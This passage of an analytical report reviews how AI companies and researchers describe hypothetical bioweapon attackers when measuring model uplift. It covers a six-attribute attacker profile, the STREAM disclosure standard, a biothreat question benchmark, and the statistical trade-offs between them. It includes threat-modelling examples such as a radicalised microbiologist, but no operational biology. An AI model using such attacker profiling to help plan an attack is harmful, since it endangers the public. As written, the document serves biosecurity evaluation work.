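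Reviewers also questioned Righetti's use of the same chance of escalation and the same death toll for successful attackers from all three groups. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that the chance of escalation differed between groups. One reviewer expected molecular biologists with doctorates to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. If the true figure were 100, and the third group were no more dangerous than the STEM graduates, people with doctorates would account for about 93% of the deaths that AI adds, instead of 12%. A trial of novices would then miss most of the danger.

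## Proposals for a common description of attackers

Righetti sorted people by education partly because governments publish figures on it, although he recognised that wealth or drive might matter too. Zhang, who surveyed the companies' policies, proposes replacing the single skill label with six separate attributes for each attacker. He developed the scheme as a master's project at Tsinghua University, mainly for developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But he thinks every developer should fill in such a profile before designing a test.

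### Six scales

Each attribute has its own scale.

| Attribute | Levels | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | 5 | writes prompts in existing interfaces | makes breakthroughs that go beyond known methods |
| Prior domain knowledge | 5 | has no relevant knowledge | has intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | 5 | one to four people who do everything | an institution of 100 or more |
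| Operational infrastructure | 4 | publicly available resources | large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | 5 | under $1,000 | over $10 million |
| Time horizon | 5 | under a day | over six months |

Infrastructure means what attackers already control, and financial capacity means what they could still buy. Separate scales make a group like Aum Shinrikyo easier to describe. An analyst could rate the cult at or near the top for money and lower for prior knowledge, without deciding which mattered more.

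Zhang based the levels for money and time on records of past attacks. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, which puts them in the two lowest levels. For time, he used 272 American cases, a quarter of which took more than 285 days to plan. The top level includes both seven-month and three-year plots, so it covers more than a quarter of those cases. This is a serious loss of detail for biology, because the median respondent in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought a STEM graduate's chance of making a virus would double between six months of effort and a year.

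### Five levels of prior knowledge

Prior knowledge is the expertise someone has before getting help from AI, so it is the attribute closest to the skill tiers in other studies.

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 1. Uninformed | lacks relevant knowledge |
| 2. Aware | knows the concepts and can follow a protocol |
| 3. Educated | has some specific expertise and can plan an approach |
| 4. Skilled | carries out the work and solves problems independently |
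| 5. Authoritative | has intuitive mastery and is highly innovative |

Someone reaches level 2 by learning the basic ideas and level 3 by specialising enough to plan work instead of only following instructions. Level 4 takes practice, because the person now has to do the work and fix it when it fails. At level 5, they no longer have to reason through each step and can invent new methods.

This order suits a student who learns theory before training at the bench, but it fits other people less well. An experienced technician without a degree might be able to run and repair a procedure (level 4) but not plan a project (level 3). RAND's "black" team planned well with no experience in biology.

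The scale also treats biology as a single domain. Our molecular biologist is at level 4 for joining DNA and perhaps level 2 or 3 for growing a virus. If an evaluator gives her a 4, her entry will look the same as a practising virologist's.

In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND draw on their own tests of AI systems that carry out multi-step scientific work. According to Zhang, they recommend specifying the level and domain of human expertise and the resources that a test assumes. They also warn that even very small differences in participants' expertise can have large and unexpected effects on performance. An evaluator who followed this advice could describe the molecular biologist as skilled in molecular biology and aware in virology. With those few extra words, readers would know that she could still learn a good deal from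 a model.

### Filling in a profile

Zhang works through the example of a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology. The researcher works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has been pursuing the plan for several months, with little money and little experience of AI beyond basic consumer products. His profile reads:

| Attribute | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
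| Technical sophistication with AI | 2 of 5 | runs and controls their own copy of a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 of 5 | can plan an approach |
| Organisational capacity | 1 of 5 | works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | 2 of 4 | has restricted or institutional access |
| Financial capacity | 1 of 5 | has under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | 4 of 5 | spends one to six months |

Because the attacker in this profile already knows the subject, Zhang suggests that tests focus more on whether a model helps with planning than on whether it can supply facts. He also suggests recruiting people with doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates. Listing money and infrastructure separately is useful too, because Righetti's model leaves out people who can't raise at least $10,000 for equipment, but this researcher has a university laboratory and may not need to buy much.

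Two of the entries are doubtful. Someone who has used only basic consumer products belongs at level 1 for AI, not level 2. A microbiologist with graduate training may be able to do laboratory work and solve problems alone, and would then belong at level 4 for knowledge.

Zhang's other example, a small group of cybercriminals, has similar problems. He describes the group's fluency with AI as "intermediate" but rates it at level 3, which he calls "advanced". He also rates its infrastructure at level 3, which means that the group owns it, but describes it as rented. At least three of the 12 entries in his two examples therefore don't match his definitions. These are probably slips, but other people will find the levels at least as hard to apply as he did.

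Amazon's trial is harder to describe in these terms. A final-year student in its biology part might be at level 3 for knowledge, while someone who had just passed an introductory course might be at level 2, or at level 1 if the course included no practical work. The scheme allows ranges, so an evaluator could enter "1–3", but that covers more than half of the scale. Eligibility depended on education, so participants' skill with AI could also have varied widely.

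The remaining entries depend on whether the profile describes the participant or the imagined attacker. Each person wrote a plan alone, which suggests the lowest level for organisation. But money and infrastructure depended on the attacker profiles and resource limits that Gupta and colleagues gave the participants, not on their own resources. Time is the easiest field to get wrong, because a six-hour writing session looks like the lowest level, but Zhang's time horizon covers the whole project, including preparation, and the plan could have described months of work. A trial therefore needs one profile for the people it recruits and another for the attacker they represent, with an explanation of any differences between them.

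### What developers should disclose

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, including Righetti, set out what a company should disclose when it publishes the results of chemical and biological tests on a new model. They developed this standard with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They criticize some reports for claiming that a model scored above the human average without defining how expert those humans were.

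When a company compares a model with people, STREAM asks it to disclose:

- who the people were and how the company recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's
- how the company elicited their performance, which would presumably include matters such as pay and time limits.

According to STREAM, a company that doesn't use a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. Companies should also describe any human graders and how much they agreed with one another.

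The study that compared novices with experts on written biology tests would fail the first of these questions for two of its expert groups. Liu and colleagues' benchmark for AI agents would do much better, because they reported their experts' qualifications, pay and time limits.

Still, McCaslin and colleagues aim to improve reporting, not the tests themselves. A company could choose a poor group of experts, describe it fully and meet the standard. Companies following the checklist would describe the people but not rate them on a common scale, so readers would still have to decide whether one company's "experts" resembled another's. The checklist mainly covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance for human uplift trials, where participants' skill matters most.

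Companies may worry that disclosure would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. This is sensible for test questions and model answers, but companies should rarely need it for participants' backgrounds, since knowing that 20 people had doctorates in virology doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

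### Questions written by experts and non-experts

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) try to build differences in attackers' skill into the benchmark. The work comes from Frontier Design Group and Nemesys Insights, the firm that helped run Amazon's trial. They argue that earlier benchmarks focus on sophisticated threats and neglect attackers with little skill, who are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model and can still do substantial harm.

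The first of these reasons is compatible with Righetti's assumption that people with doctorates are individually the most likely to try, because there are far more people without doctorates. Multiplying his figures for group size and intent gives about 0.05 attempts a year by people with doctorates, 0.6 by STEM graduates and 2 by everyone else.

Ten specialists first divided a biological attack into 117 tasks, which cover only bacterial threats. Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote questions an attacker might ask while attempting each task. At least three people, including at least one expert, wrote questions for every task. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability with little or no technical background in biology, including some who studied terrorism. Ackerman and colleagues accept that they can't recruit real attackers, and assume that people who study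 terrorists can imitate how terrorists think.

The framework represents skill levels through its choice of question writers, and it distinguishes only experts from non-experts. The writers produced 2,991 questions, which the researchers cut to 1,361 by merging duplicates and removing questions that made no sense or that people could easily answer without AI. They also reworded some questions to make them clearer or technically accurate.

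This editing makes the questions better test items but less like what a novice would type, since part of being a novice is not knowing what to ask. If a novice's question rests on a misunderstanding, a model might give a useless answer to the original and an excellent answer to the corrected version. The benchmark could then overstate how much help the novice would get. One way to check would be to give the same model both versions and compare the answers.

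### The case for a shared scale and the objections

The main argument for a common description is that measuring uplift consistently requires a shared starting point, which depends on more than knowledge. Suppose two companies test people at level 2 for knowledge, and a model raises the success rate by 8 percentage points in both trials. One company provides a stocked laboratory, so the rate rises from 20% to 28%. The other makes participants find their own equipment, so the rate rises from 4% to 12%. The first company would report a 1.4-fold increase and the second a threefold increase. Readers could see why the results differed if both companies had published their assumptions about infrastructure.

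Publishing a profile in advance would also stop a company from choosing its definition after seeing the results. In the earlier example of a trial with 100 people, that choice could change the result from no uplift to a tripling. Zhang proposes a public registry where companies would file their attacker profiles before they know the results, as economists do with plans for their trials. Preventing companies from choosing definitions afterwards is probably the strongest argument for his scheme, because it holds even if no two companies ever test the same kind of attacker.

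Companies might object that they face different threats. A developer of open-weight models has to consider people who can alter the model, while one that keeps its model on its own servers may worry more about people who use it through a chat window. Zhang replies that a common vocabulary doesn't require companies to agree on which attackers matter, and that it would make their disagreements explicit. That is right, but trials that use different attacker profiles would still measure different things, so their results wouldn't be comparable. Companies could produce comparable results by testing one agreed profile alongside their own, although they would have to pay for the extra trial.

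Another objection is that more attributes mean smaller groups. The six scales allow 12,500 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5), and nobody could test more than a few of them. Even a modest split makes small gains harder to detect. In the earlier calculation for Amazon's biology trial, with about 47 people in each group, the smallest gain that researchers could reliably detect was about 1.0 point. If they divide each group equally among three levels of knowledge and analyse each level separately, the smallest detectable gain rises to about 1.8 points. If they also divide people by three levels of skill with AI, each subgroup has only about five people, and the figure rises to about 3.1 points.

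This is a good reason not to analyse every combination separately, but recording the attributes takes very little effort. The organisers usually set the money, infrastructure and time for everyone, so in a trial of individuals the main differences are in knowledge and skill with AI. Recording those differences can also make the results more precise. In an earlier example, a trial that mixed students and graduates needed about 56% more people. If the researchers know who is a graduate, they can compare participants within each group and then combine the two results, which removes most of the extra noise without recruiting anyone else.

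The hardest problem is deciding where one level ends and the next begins. Zhang wants each level to have observable criteria. Money and time meet that standard, since anyone can check whether a budget is above $50,000. Whether someone "can plan an approach" is much harder to check without testing them. Organisation is also hard to classify. RAND's three-member red teams are at level 1 by size, but their members had different specialties, and defined roles are a feature of level 3.

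Even if two evaluators have an 80% chance of agreeing on each attribute, they will agree on all six only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), assuming their disagreements are independent. Zhang judged his scheme against a published checklist for classifications and found that its levels were distinct, but he doesn't report asking several people to rate the same attacker. Such a test would be an easy and useful next step.

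His comparison with company ratings suggests that a shared list of attributes could remove only part of the disagreement. Six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues often disagree, but according to a study he cites, only 38% of the divergence comes from differences in which attributes they cover. Evaluators who adopted his six attributes might still disagree about how to measure them.

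### Moving from proposals to practice

Zhang wants companies to include all six attributes in their safety policies and explain, in the report on each new model, how every test took them into account. An outside auditor would check both documents. In June 2026 this was still a proposal, and his paper doesn't name any developer that uses the scale. Anthropic's July 2026 policy went partly in the opposite direction, giving less detail than before about the less skilled attacker.

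The other two schemes were also at an early stage when they came out. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM a first version and invite companies, researchers and regulators to use and improve it. Ackerman and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Nemesys has since helped with trials for Amazon and Reflection AI, which gives the firm a way to bring its ideas into company testing. However, participants in those trials wrote plans, and the trials are not evidence that either company uses the benchmark.

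A company could adopt parts of these proposals without waiting for the rest of the industry. For example, it could state the level and domain of participants' expertise, as Paskov and colleagues recommend. This would require no new institution and add perhaps a paragraph to a model report. An audited registry would need money, staff and some agreement about which details to keep secret.
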